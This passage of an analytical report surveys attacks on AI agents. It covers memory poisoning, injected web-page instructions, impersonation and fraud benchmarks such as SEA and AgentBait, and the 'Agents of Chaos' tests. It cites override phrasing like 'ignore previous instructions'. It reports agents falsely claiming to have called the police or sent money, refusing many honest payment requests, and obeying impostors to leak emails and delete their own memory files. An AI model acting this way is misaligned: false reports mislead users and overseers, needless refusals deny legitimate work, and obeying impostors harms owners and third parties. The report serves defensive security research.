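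The companies were genuine businesses, and one sold security products. Free software can make such buttons, so a company doesn't need any expertise to try this.

Microsoft counted attempts to plant memories, and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. It doesn't trace any bad decision to a planted memory. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions based on a biased recommendation is hypothetical.

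These instructions, like the copied web-page prompt that Greshake and colleagues describe, fit more than one kind of attack and reach the assistant as the user's own message, so provenance tracking could miss them. The privilege at stake was the user's right to change what their assistant remembers. The assistant could have protected it by showing the user the exact sentence and asking before saving it. It could also have treated a request that came with a link as text from the website.

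ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which the attack worked without anyone clicking a button. A travel assistant used a browser tool to read a web page that contained hidden text. A separate program extracted all the page's words, visible and hidden, and passed them to the model as plain text. The assistant stored the planted text as a useful fact. When the user later asked for travel advice, it recommended a fake provider.

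Forcepoint proposes scoring each new memory for risk before the assistant saves it. The software could then reject the riskiest ones, label them as untrusted or ask the user about them.

A change to memory usually does its damage through a later action, such as a booking with the fake provider. A guard on payments would still apply to that booking. But a guard that checks where the provider's name came from may wrongly identify the agent's memory as the source, because the original web page is no longer in the agent's context. For provenance tracking to work across sessions, the stored note has to keep the page's provenance label.

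### What the web scans counted

Two scans published in April 2026 looked for injections on the public web. In one, Google searched for phrases typical of injections in Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. It then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and finished with a manual review. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

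Google doesn't give the counts behind that 32% rise, so it could have been from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Many of the injections were pranks, promotion or instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were instructions to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion example it examined was unlikely to work.

The other scan came from Forcepoint. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten web pages with instructions for AI agents. One had directions for paying $5,000 through PayPal, and another was written to send agents to a donation link on Stripe, a payment service. A third had a command to delete what appeared to be a backup folder.

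Sewani concludes that attackers have "actively weaponized" injection across the web, but his evidence is the planted text, and he doesn't report that any agent made a payment or deleted anything. The purpose of some texts is also uncertain. One may belong to a puzzle, because it asks for a secret key and tells agents not to reveal "the flag", which is what players try to find in hacking competitions. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

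A larger published count suggests that few people who plant such text want an agent to take a serious action. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. It confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and sorted them by aim. Some injections had more than one aim, so the counts for each aim add up to more than 15,387.

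| Aim of the planted text | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI agent | 3,096 |
| Replace the agent's task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The first group included 157 attempts to make the system run a command, such as deleting a database. Payments had no separate category. Customer-support agents were the main targets of both data theft and attempts to run commands, which fits the idea that people target agents with access to something valuable.

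Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections by having 13 models summarise pages containing them, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the planted text in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received a version that kept the page's structure. The Forcepoint travel assistant also received plain text, which may help explain why it treated a hidden passage as ordinary advice. Following an instruction while writing a summary is easier than completing a payment, so these rates don't measure how often an agent would send money.

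All these scans begin by searching for known phrases, so they can miss injections that are worded differently. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tried to override the agent's task directly, but they had searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". OpenAI's example email about job descriptions and budgets relied on sounding like routine office work, and a scan of this kind could easily miss a web page written the same way. The scans also don't cover private inboxes, where an attack like EchoLeak would arrive.

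There is also no comparable count for the other kinds of attack, because outsiders can't crawl support chats or phone calls. The scans show that people who write injections have thought of payments, deletion and theft, but not whether they prefer different actions from attackers who type into a chat or phone a user.

### Payments and disclosures through deception

The Instagram takeovers are the clearest recorded case of real attackers using a false identity to get something from an agent. The evidence about payments comes from demonstrations. GPT-Red got OpenAI's vending-machine agent to order stock by posing as an administrator, and He, Han and colleagues measured losses from impersonation with simulated money. In a live laboratory, agents also obeyed strangers who had no authority over them.

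A demonstration from July 2026 shows how a false identity can give an attacker access to private data without persuasion. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), the company Manifold Security examined Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in the user's browser. The extension starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether a click was real, so another extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

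The attack used the user's privileges and relied on the false assumption that the user had made the request. If the user had chosen a mode that lets Claude act without asking, the reading happened silently. "Social engineering" doesn't describe this attack well, because the attacker didn't have to tell anyone a story. Checking that the click came from a person would have stopped it, but training the model to distrust suspicious language would not have helped, because there was no such language to detect.

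A real case like the phone call that deceived Mara is harder to find. The closest is Microsoft's summary buttons, which mislead the user into giving the assistant an instruction. But they involve no phone call, and their immediate effect is only to add a note to the assistant's memory.

This gap is weak evidence that such frauds don't happen. The company's log would look normal afterwards, as in Mara's case. The customer would probably report a scam to the bank or the police, and neither would have much reason to record that an AI agent carried out the last step. The fraud also wouldn't get its own catalogue number, as EchoLeak did, because those numbers are given to flaws in products and not to lies told over the phone.

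### The same actions with different privileges

The next table shows which kinds of attack have led to which harmful actions. "Seen in the wild" means that real attackers got an agent to take the action. "Demonstrated" means that researchers did so, on a real product or in a simulation. "Not found" means that the incidents and experiments described so far include no successful attack of that kind, though one may have happened. Planted text counts only if an agent acted on it.

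| Action | Direct attack | Injection attack | Social-engineering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Demonstrated: models reveal hidden instructions | Demonstrated: EchoLeak and ShadowLeak | Demonstrated: a fake click makes Claude read private data |
| Payment | Not found | Demonstrated in simulated banking; real pages contain attempts | Demonstrated: the vending machine's purchase |
| Account change | Seen in the wild: Instagram | Not found | Seen in the wild: the same Instagram case |
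| Deletion | Not found | Not found; real pages contain attempts | Not found; the vending machine cancelled a customer's order |
| Code execution | Not found | Not found; real pages contain attempts | Not found |
| Lasting change to memory | Not found | Demonstrated: Forcepoint's travel assistant | Demonstrated by Microsoft; companies have made real attempts |

The disclosure row best supports the idea that all three kinds of attack lead to the same harmful actions. Reddy and Gujral trace the direct version to 2022, when researchers described how a user could get a model to reveal its hidden instructions. For payments, the simulated case is the replaced payment file in Garby and colleagues' experiments.

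Both cells marked "seen in the wild" rest on the same incident, so the table can't show that real attackers use different methods for different goals. The empty cells are equally weak evidence of specialisation. Researchers have written far more about injection than about strangers who simply ask, which alone could explain the empty cells in the first column. The code execution row probably understates the risk most, because running commands is part of a coding agent's ordinary work.

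The agent's tools explain the harmful actions better than the kind of attack does. Meta's assistant was connected to account recovery, and attackers took over accounts. Copilot could read files and display answers, and researchers leaked files through an answer. The vending-machine agent controlled prices and orders, and GPT-Red changed both. A developer could learn more about the likely damage from a list of the agent's tools than from a description of its attackers. These cases don't prove that tools alone decide the outcome, since attackers also choose targets that have the tools they want.

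The attacks differ more clearly in whose privileges they use. Someone who types into an agent under his own account gains only if the agent can do things that he can't. A dishonest employee who asks his own Copilot for confidential files, for example, should find only files he could already open. An injection lets the attacker use the victim's permissions, so it can succeed even when the agent has no permissions beyond its user's.

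For this reason, limiting every session to its own user's permissions would have prevented the Instagram takeovers but not EchoLeak. It would not have stopped the fake click in Chrome either, because Claude was working inside the real user's accounts.

Guarding an action may therefore require more than one check. Suppose the shop's software checks whether the person in the chat may see a customer's purchase history before the agent discloses it. This stops a stranger who asks for Mara's history. But if Mara herself asks the agent to compare her past orders with products on a web page, and the page contains an instruction to send her history elsewhere, the check passes because Mara may see her own history. The shop also needs to check where the data is going.

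The checks on the person and the destination can both run at the point where data leaves the agent, and neither depends on the kind of attack. This supports guarding a few actions, provided that each guard includes both checks. They don't yet protect a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to send her own data to an address she now believes is safe.

### What data would settle the question

Incident reports would answer more if companies recorded the same facts each time:

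- how the text that changed the agent's behaviour reached it, including any earlier session that stored it
- whose permission each harmful tool call used
- what the tool call did, and whether anything stopped it
- what the user or the agent wrongly believed about who was asking

Meta's letter covers the second and third points fairly well, but it doesn't include what the attackers told the assistant. Reports would also have to include failed attempts and the number of agents that had each tool. Otherwise, a large number of leaks might show only that many more agents can read files than can make payments.

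Cases that begin with a phone call would need an extra step. Banks and police forces could ask fraud victims whether an AI agent carried out the transaction, and pass the answers on to whoever collects the reports.

An experiment could separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the tools. Researchers would give one agent the tools for all six actions in the table and try to trigger each action with all three kinds of attack, using equal effort and the same safeguards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 5% and 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 430 independent attempts for each of the 18 combinations, or roughly 7,700 in all. That isn't far beyond the 5,200 trials that Khodayari and colleagues ran, although rewording one attack 430 times wouldn't give 430 independent results.

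The experiment would show which actions each kind of attack can produce, but not which ones criminals choose, because the researchers would have set the goals themselves. A company deciding which actions to guard against first would need the incident reports.

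## Does resistance to one kind of attack carry over to another?

Without such reports, a company can't be sure which attacks to expect. This would matter less if a model that resisted one kind of attack also resisted the others. The web shop could then choose a model with good results on injection tests and expect it to resist the fake colleague too. If resistance doesn't carry over, those results could give the shop false confidence.

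Most of the evidence comes from comparing models to see whether those that do well against one kind of attack also do well against another. Developers would learn more if researchers trained a model against injections and then tried to deceive it, but few have done so.

### A test of fraud against agents

SEA, the simulated environment in which an impersonator starts by asking for $50 for parking, was designed by He and colleagues to measure an agent's resistance to deception. Its 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, cover eight areas of daily life, such as payments, shopping, work and travel. The team based them on real fraud cases and consulted anti-fraud specialists. In each task, the agent has access to a user's bank accounts, contacts and passwords, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 plays the attacker.

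The tasks have four levels of difficulty:

1. The attacker knows almost nothing about the user, and the agent can check the story, for example by phoning the relative whom the attacker claims to be.
2. The attacker knows basic facts, such as the names of relatives, and the agent can still check.
3. The attacker knows private details, such as medical results and recent transfers, and nobody answers the agent's calls or messages.
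4. The attacker knows the same details, and accomplices answer the calls and confirm the story.

Besides the attacker's success rate, SEA measures the size of the loss, the share of possible checks the agent made, how long it took to recognise the attack, and how often it claimed to have done something it hadn't.

On the Chinese tasks, the attacker's success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The standard instructions told every agent to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel, but none of the 11 models made more than 31.6% of the checks available to it. GPT-6 made only 13.8% of these checks, so He and colleagues attribute the low success rate against it to general caution.

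Attacks became much more successful at the third level. He et al. conclude that working checks are the main protection, but the attacker also gains private details at that level, so the design can't separate the effect of those details from the effect of losing working checks. Checks are useless when the attacker controls the answers. In one fourth-level task, the agent DeepSeek-v4 ran all five available checks, accomplices confirmed the story each time, and the agent sent $6,550.

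### Adding commands to the deception

He and colleagues then ran the same tasks under their second condition, in which the attacker also gives explicit orders. The table gives the attacker's success rate for seven of the models:

| Model | Chinese, deception alone | Chinese, with commands | English, deception alone | English, with commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
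| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 66.2% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 27.5% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Each percentage comes from 160 tasks, so the largest changes are far too big to be due to chance. On the Chinese tasks, commands raised the number of successful attacks from 29 to 110 on GPT-5.4 but lowered it from 56 to 25 on Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Each model also changed in the same direction on the English tasks.

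He and colleagues suggest that Opus recognised the commands as an attack and became more cautious. It did identify attacks slightly earlier on average, at turn 36.0 instead of 39.2. But GPT-5.4 also identified them earlier, at turn 37.7 instead of 39.8, and the attacker succeeded against it far more often, so earlier recognition can't be the whole explanation.

On the Chinese tasks, commands raised the attacker's success rate against eight of the 11 models but lowered the average loss for nine. Qwen3-8B's average loss fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891 per task. According to He and colleagues, commands interrupt the gradual build-up to larger requests, because the agent either pays a small amount quickly or refuses. A fraudster willing to build up slowly might therefore steal more without them.

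### Are the two defences independent?

He et al. conclude that resisting social engineering and resisting technical attacks are "two orthogonal capability dimensions". If that is right, a model's result on one doesn't help predict its result on the other. The results for GPT-5.4 and Opus seem to support this, because GPT-5.4 did better than Opus against deception alone, but Opus did better once the attacker added commands.

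But SEA has no condition that uses commands without deception, so it doesn't measure how well each model resists commands alone. The second condition combines the two, and a model could fail it because of either.

The models' ranking also changed less between the two conditions than we would expect if the results were independent. A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items, with 1 meaning the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The correlation between the two conditions, calculated from the published success rates, is about 0.83 on the Chinese tasks and 0.77 on the English ones. Adding commands reordered the models about as much as switching language did, since the correlation between the two languages under deception alone is about 0.79.

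These correlations don't prove that one skill protects against both attacks. Both conditions contain the same deception, so an agent that believes the story without commands will often believe it with commands too.

The result for Opus also suggests that deception and commands are connected. Adding commands to the deception more than halved the attacker's success rate against Opus on the Chinese tasks. If the two were separate chances to fool an agent, adding commands could never lower that rate. Whatever Opus does in response to a command also seems to protect it from the deception, which is a form of carry-over within a single conversation.

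The comparison is further limited because the commands came in the attacker's own messages, not in a document or a tool result. Developers train agents to distrust commands in tool results, and that training may not extend to a chat. *AutoPI* cites an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which training to recognise injections in tool results left early versions of the model more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted. GPT-5.4 could therefore be strongly resistant to planted documents despite its poor result in SEA.

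Using one model as the attacker could also have distorted the results. GPT-5.4 may write commands that work unusually well on GPT models or unusually badly on Opus, and the agents might have ranked differently against another attacker. He et al. acknowledge that their attacker may have its own biases.

SEA therefore supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, namely that a low attack success rate for deception doesn't guarantee a low rate when the same fraudster adds commands. Testing against only one kind of attack is thus risky for the shop, even if the two forms of resistance have a lot in common.

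### Whether an improvement carries over

SEA provides better evidence on carry-over because He and colleagues retested the same models after changing their instructions. They gave GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 a safety prompt with five rules, which covered checking the identity of anyone who asks for money, keeping passwords off outside web pages, and not letting urgency override a check. None of the rules mentioned orders to ignore safety rules.

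Qwen3-8B was also trained with a method called META-SEA, in which GPT-5.4 writes fraud scripts, tries them on the model, and revises them after studying the transcripts. Qwen3-8B earns rewards for checking claims and resisting pressure, and penalties for dangerous actions such as transferring money. The training includes two honest requests for every three attacks, so the model can't do well by refusing everything.

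The next table shows how each change affected the attacker's success rate:

| Model and change | Tasks | Deception alone | With commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, safety prompt | Chinese | 18.1% to 0.6% | 68.8% to 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4, safety prompt | English | 43.1% to 16.3% | 72.5% to 70.6% |
| GLM-5, safety prompt | Chinese | 61.8% to 36.9% | 56.2% to 50.0% |
| GLM-5, safety prompt | English | 53.7% to 35.0% | 23.8% to 21.3% |
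| Qwen3-8B, META-SEA training | Chinese | 84.3% to 38.8% | 86.2% to 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, META-SEA training | English | 90.0% to 41.3% | 94.4% to 53.1% |

The safety prompt's protection against deception mostly did not carry over to commands. On the Chinese tasks, it stopped all but one of the 160 deceptive attacks on GPT-5.4, but only about a third of the attacks that had succeeded with commands. On the English tasks, it made almost no difference against commands. A company that tested its new prompt only against impersonators would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

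The 0.6% also came with many refusals of honest requests. He and colleagues gave the agents 40 such requests in Chinese, from real contacts who confirmed them when asked. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of these without the safety prompt and 55% with it. An agent that refuses most requests for money will rarely pay a fraudster, but the user could get much the same protection by denying it access to the bank account.

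META-SEA's benefit carried over better. On the Chinese tasks, training cut the attack success rate by 45.5 percentage points for deception alone and by 34.9 points when the attacker added commands. He et al. don't mention commands in the training scripts. If the scripts contained none, training against deception also helped against attacks that combined deception with commands.

A less encouraging possibility is that training only removed part of the weakness to deception that both conditions share. Before training, Qwen3-8B was so easy to deceive that commands added only 1.9 points on the Chinese tasks. The model may also have learned to resist GPT-5.4's attacks in particular, since GPT-5.4 wrote the training attacks and carried out the test. He and colleagues wrote separate tasks for the test, but they didn't try another attacker on the trained model or plant instructions in its documents.

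The trained model did become more discriminating. It made 24.7% of the possible checks on the Chinese tasks, up from 9.9%, and its average loss fell from ¥3,536 to ¥562. It completed 87.5% of the honest requests, down from 100%, and checked first in 77.5% of them, up from 12.5%.

### "I have called the police"

A low success rate can be misleading if the agent only says that it acted. SEA counts how often an agent claims to have taken an action, such as calling the police, without making the matching tool call. Over the 160 Chinese tasks with deception alone, GPT-6 made 54 such claims and Opus 4.6 made 195, more than one per task.

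An agent's false claims to have acted can make it look more resistant than it is. If an agent tells a fraudster that it has sent the money but never makes the transfer, SEA counts this as a failed attack, even though the agent believed the story. When the attacker added commands on the Chinese tasks, GPT-5.4's false claims fell from 64 to 18 while successful attacks rose. The commands may have led it to make some transfers that it would otherwise only have claimed to make, but SEA wasn't designed to test this.

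The safety prompt raised GLM-5's false claims from 187 to 221 but lowered GPT-5.4's from 64 to 52. META-SEA cut Qwen3-8B's from 120 to 37, even though the training didn't reward the model for avoiding false claims. Users also need honest reports for their safety, because someone who believes the agent has called the police may not call the police themselves.

### Deceptive web pages without commands

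An attacker can also deceive an agent through a web page, without any conversation. *When Bots Take the Bait* calls this AgentBait and tests it with 500 web tasks. Each page is designed to get the agent to do something risky, such as give permission to track its user's location, download an untrusted file or enter a bank card number. The page might claim official authority, offer a prize or present the risky action as the last step of a form.

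AgentBait is another attack that is delivered like an injection but works by deception. Its text makes the harmful step look like part of the user's task, rather than telling the agent to abandon that task.

The researchers tested five open-source programs, called frameworks, that let a model operate a browser, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, ranging from 62.6% to 72.0% across frameworks. The agents gave away permissions most often, at 80.9%, and disclosed sensitive data such as card numbers least often, at 56.4%. Their training evidently made them more careful about some kinds of harm than others.

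Deception explains only some of these successes. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked agents to register for a course and added a risky step at the end of the form. Agents took the step 55.0% of the time when no wording justified it, and 78.4% of the time when a sentence presented it as necessary to complete the registration.

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the 67.5% figure is a poor guide to current agents. The SEA results show that newer models can still be deceived, but the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable because SEA's attacker could hold a long conversation and change tactics, while the pages in AgentBait were fixed.

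The researchers also built a defence called SUPERVISOR, which checks each action before the browser carries it out. It first compares the page with known facts, such as the address of the person the user wants to reply to. It then uses the user's request to limit which operations the agent may perform and how sensitive the data it enters may be. If the user asked the agent to read reviews, for example, SUPERVISOR would block a download.

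SUPERVISOR cut the attack success rate by 78.1% on average, which would lower a rate of 67.5% to about 15%. AGrail, the next best defence, cut it by 63.9%. It writes a safety checklist for the task and tests each action against it. General warnings in the agent's instructions helped least. On tasks without attacks, agents completed 81.7% with no defence, 79.0% with SUPERVISOR and 72.4% with AGrail.

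This kind of check might also work against injected commands, because it compares the action with the user's request and doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the page. If the employee had asked only for a summary, the hidden line in the shop's ticket attachment would fail the check. The researchers didn't test explicit injections, so this is a prediction based on the design.

The design also needs good information about the task. In one attack that only SUPERVISOR stopped, the researchers had told the agent in advance that a job application required no sensitive information, so a request for an ID number was obviously wrong. Few real users would tell the agent this. SUPERVISOR missed attacks when the user's request was vague, such as "complete the form".

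### Persuasion inside injection attacks

*AutoPI* merges the kinds of attack further by treating social engineering as a way to write an injection. It uses a catalogue that sorts injections into six classes by how the attacker constructs the text. One class is social engineering, which includes false authority, urgency, emotional appeals and claims that other people have already complied. Others include faking the source of the text, hiding its meaning from filters and presenting the request as fiction.

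The AutoPI software has a language model write an injection using each of 132 detailed methods from the catalogue, and then rewrite the ones that fail. Its developers compared it with three other automated attackers on AgentDojo, using an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the agent. They ran AutoPI in two ways, once to try every method and once to keep improving a single strong injection:

| Attacker | Scenarios in which the attack succeeded | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
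|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, trying every method | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, improving one strong injection | 68.2% | 20 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |

The success rates compare attackers given roughly equal computing power, but for some attackers the technique counts come from longer runs. The third rival, AutoDojo, doesn't support the hardest group of tasks.

Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained to succeed as often as possible, relied heavily on social engineering. More than 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent was obliged to comply. A defence against injections would therefore have to handle a lot of persuasion, even if its developer regarded social engineering as a separate problem.

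These percentages don't show that the authority claims caused the success, because the successful injections from Climbing the Hill and the other rivals typically combined five or six methods, and a language model did the labelling. *When Bots Take the Bait* tested the effect of authority more directly by removing words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from its pages. This lowered the average success rate by 14.3%, so authority helps but isn't essential.

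Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to attack, and none of the automated attackers succeeded in more than 6 of 97 scenarios. AutoPI's successes came from five of the six classes, so the model had no single obvious weak point. Its resistance seems to carry over from one style of injection to another, including the persuasive style. But a typical successful AutoPI injection against Qwen3.6-35B was 31 words long, which is a very different test from a half-hour conversation in which someone posing as a mother describes her husband's hospital bills.

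Resistance can vary even between injection techniques. *AutoPI* cites Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios but in only 36% when the attacker had to fake turns in the conversation. The less restricted attacker could have used the same technique and succeeded at least as often, but it evidently didn't use it enough. A test that lets the attacker choose its technique can therefore miss a serious weakness.

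Training can also make a model worse at resisting attacks it hasn't practised against. *AutoPI* describes another experiment in which the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after researchers added many similar injections to a model's training. Like the Opus 5.5 example, this is a reason to doubt that more practice against one attack is always harmless.

### One model under direct and injected attacks

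There is less evidence on whether resistance to direct attacks carries over to injections. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tests open models on both and finds that elaborate jailbreaks often work on models with weaker safety training, while models with stronger training resist them but refuse more requests or fail without explanation. Filters around the model helped against simple attacks but much less against long, complex ones. These findings concern the strength of safety training and the complexity of attacks, so they don't establish whether a model that resists jailbreaks will also ignore instructions planted in a document.

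The industrial-document tests by Watson and colleagues offer an indirect clue. On average, attacks succeeded about 11% of the time against the most resistant model and about 90% against the least resistant. If those averages give equal weight to attacks through the prompt and through the source document, each route succeeded at most about 22% of the time against the first model and at least about 80% against the second. Resistance to one route would then go with resistance to the other in these two models, but the pattern may not hold for the models between them.

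Training results weakly support the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, which improved its resistance to both direct attacks and injections, though only slightly on the public injection test. Carry-over is plausible here because both attacks involved a lower-ranked instruction that conflicted with a higher-ranked one. A message from a fake colleague can avoid that conflict.

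Resistance to one injection attack seems to carry over, to some extent, to others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models, in settings that included coding and computer use. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

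That general resistance has limits. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested the same injected text in a tool's output and in the tool's description, which tells the agent what the tool does, and found that the models' resistance depended on the location. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found something similar for direct attacks. It kept the model and the jailbreak the same but gave the model different personas beforehand. The attack's success rate in the model's ordinary state didn't fully describe the model's resistance under those personas.

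If moving or reframing the same text can change the result, then different results from two studies of different attacks may have little to do with the kind of attack. The difference could come from where the text was placed, the agent's instructions or the attacker's skill.

### An experiment that would settle it

The evidence on defences has many gaps, including how a defence affects attacks it wasn't built for. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had directly tested only 278 of these, or 42%. The review's eight classes of attack don't include social engineering.

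A first experiment could repair SEA's design by adding the missing condition. Each agent would have the same tools and the same harmful action to avoid, such as changing Mara's recovery address. Researchers would test four versions of the request: a plain one, one with a false story, one with a command to ignore the rules, and one with both. The plain request matters because AgentBait's agents often took the risky step without any persuasion. Each version would arrive in the user's chat, in a message from a contact and in a tool result, which makes 12 conditions.

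The researchers would need to use several different models as attackers and allow the same number of attempts in each condition. They would also need to include honest requests through each route, so that an agent couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

The experiment would need more models than SEA had. If a study of 11 models found a moderate correlation of 0.5 between resistance to deception and resistance to commands, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.85, which is compatible with both no relationship and a very strong one. With 30 models and the same correlation, it would run from about 0.17 to 0.73. Even that interval is too narrow, because models from the same developer share training methods and aren't fully independent.

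A second experiment would start with identical copies of one model, because comparing models can't show what training does. Researchers would train one copy against direct attacks, one against injections, one against impersonation and one against a mixture, using the same number of attacks for each. They would then test every copy, along with the untrained original, on all three kinds of attack.

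Suppose impersonators succeed against the original 60% of the time. If they still succeed 55% of the time against the copy trained on injections, very little protection has carried over, even if that copy resists injections well. If the rate falls to 15% and the copy still completes honest requests, most of the protection has carried over. The mixed copy would show whether a developer has to give up some protection against one attack to gain it against another.

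He and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on eight A100 graphics processors, so a well-equipped university group could run this experiment on a small model. The results might not hold for the largest models, and only the companies that develop those models can train copies to compare.

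## Can the agent or its user tell who is really asking?

Even a model that did well in all those tests couldn't reliably catch the fake colleague, because his message could match a real colleague's word for word.

An authorisation check depends on authentication, which tests whether someone is who they claim to be. The web shop's check protects Mara only if the login has matched the right person to the right account. In the Instagram takeovers, Meta's software skipped the comparison that should have linked each request to the account's owner.

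If the agent asks the user to confirm an action, she faces the same problem. Confirmation protects her only if she understands what the action will do and knows who really wants it done.

### Claims of authority in ordinary emails

Software that reads only the message has little evidence of who is really asking. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two of Meta's injection filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 8,400 professional-looking emails. The emails came in two versions that differed in one clause, which in one version claimed authority for the sender. Neither version contained phrases such as "ignore all instructions".

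The filters Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.43 and 0.59, respectively, at ranking emails that claimed authority above neutral ones. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random ranking would score about 0.5.

Meta trained these filters to detect a different kind of text, so the result is weak evidence of how well they do their intended job. Even a filter that scored 1 wouldn't solve the problem, because real managers also claim authority in emails and the filter would flag them along with the impostors.

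### Agents that worked for strangers

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested how agents treat people with no authority over them. Their study, *Agents of Chaos*, has the same title as the review by Truong-Le and colleagues. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account, a shell and access to the group-chat service Discord, and could rewrite the files that held its own instructions.

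Agents usually followed requests from researchers who didn't own them. They ran shell commands, listed and transferred files, and disclosed file contents without consulting their owners, as long as the request didn't look harmful.

In one case, a technical fault had lost a researcher's email to an agent called Ash. The researcher complained on Discord, rejected the fixes Ash offered, accused it of breaching privacy and said time was running out. The researcher then asked for a table of all emails since the previous day, supposedly to find the missing one faster. Ash supplied 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text as well, Ash handed over nine other people's emails.

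Another agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of a fictional owner whose emails contained planted secrets. Jarvis refused the researcher's direct request for a Social Security number that appeared in one of the emails, but it forwarded the whole email when asked, including the number, a bank account and medical details.

The researchers who obtained these emails didn't claim to be the owner. Jarvis reacted to a suspicious phrase, but neither agent enforced a rule about who could read the mailbox. An authorisation check would have blocked both requests.

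### The impostor who changed channels

Their eighth case did involve impersonation. A researcher had repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people, and Ash had refused, saying such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash checked the account's user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, and refused.

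Next, the researcher kept the false name but opened a new private channel. Ash could not access the earlier conversation or its own suspicions there, and it accepted the researcher as Chris because of the display name and the tone of the messages. It complied with a request to shut down and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of the people it had dealt with. Finally, it accepted a new name and gave the impostor administrative access.

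The account's user ID didn't match the owner's in either channel, but in the second Ash apparently had nothing to compare it with. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, so that every new conversation starts with it. This would help on Discord, though other services may not offer a stable ID. It would also be safer to compare the IDs in software outside the model, which could refuse any call that deletes files when they differ.

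An identity check can also go out of date. Ash agreed to write a "constitution" for its Discord server with a researcher and saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added instructions disguised as holidays with special customs. Ash refused about half of these at first, but complied with all of them after the researcher reworded them. It also enforced a list of "banned members" that the researcher had planted by removing people from the server. Checking the document when Ash saved the link would have found nothing wrong. Software would have to check who wrote each new version, or store a copy that nobody could change.

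### Impersonation that failed

The agents resisted some attacks. A researcher tried more than 14 variations of adding fake configuration settings and authority tags to harmful requests, and the agent replied that such tags grant no authority. The agent Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even though the address was the researcher's own and the researcher explained that nobody would be hurt.

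In another failed attack, a researcher emailed two agents from a personal address, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Neither agent believed the claim. They asked Andy on Discord, and he replied that it was still him.

The agents reached the right answer, but their check would have given the same answer if a thief had controlled Andy's Discord account, because the thief would have sent the same reply. The two agents then treated each other's agreement as further support, although both relied on that account. When the researcher offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof, the agents rejected those too. One objected that the researcher controlled the proposed methods. That was a good reason to refuse, but it would also have led them to reject the real Andy if he had lost his accounts.

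These cases show that such failures happen but not how often, because the researchers looked for single examples of failure and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Several people tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one found the new-channel trick, so a short test could easily have missed it.

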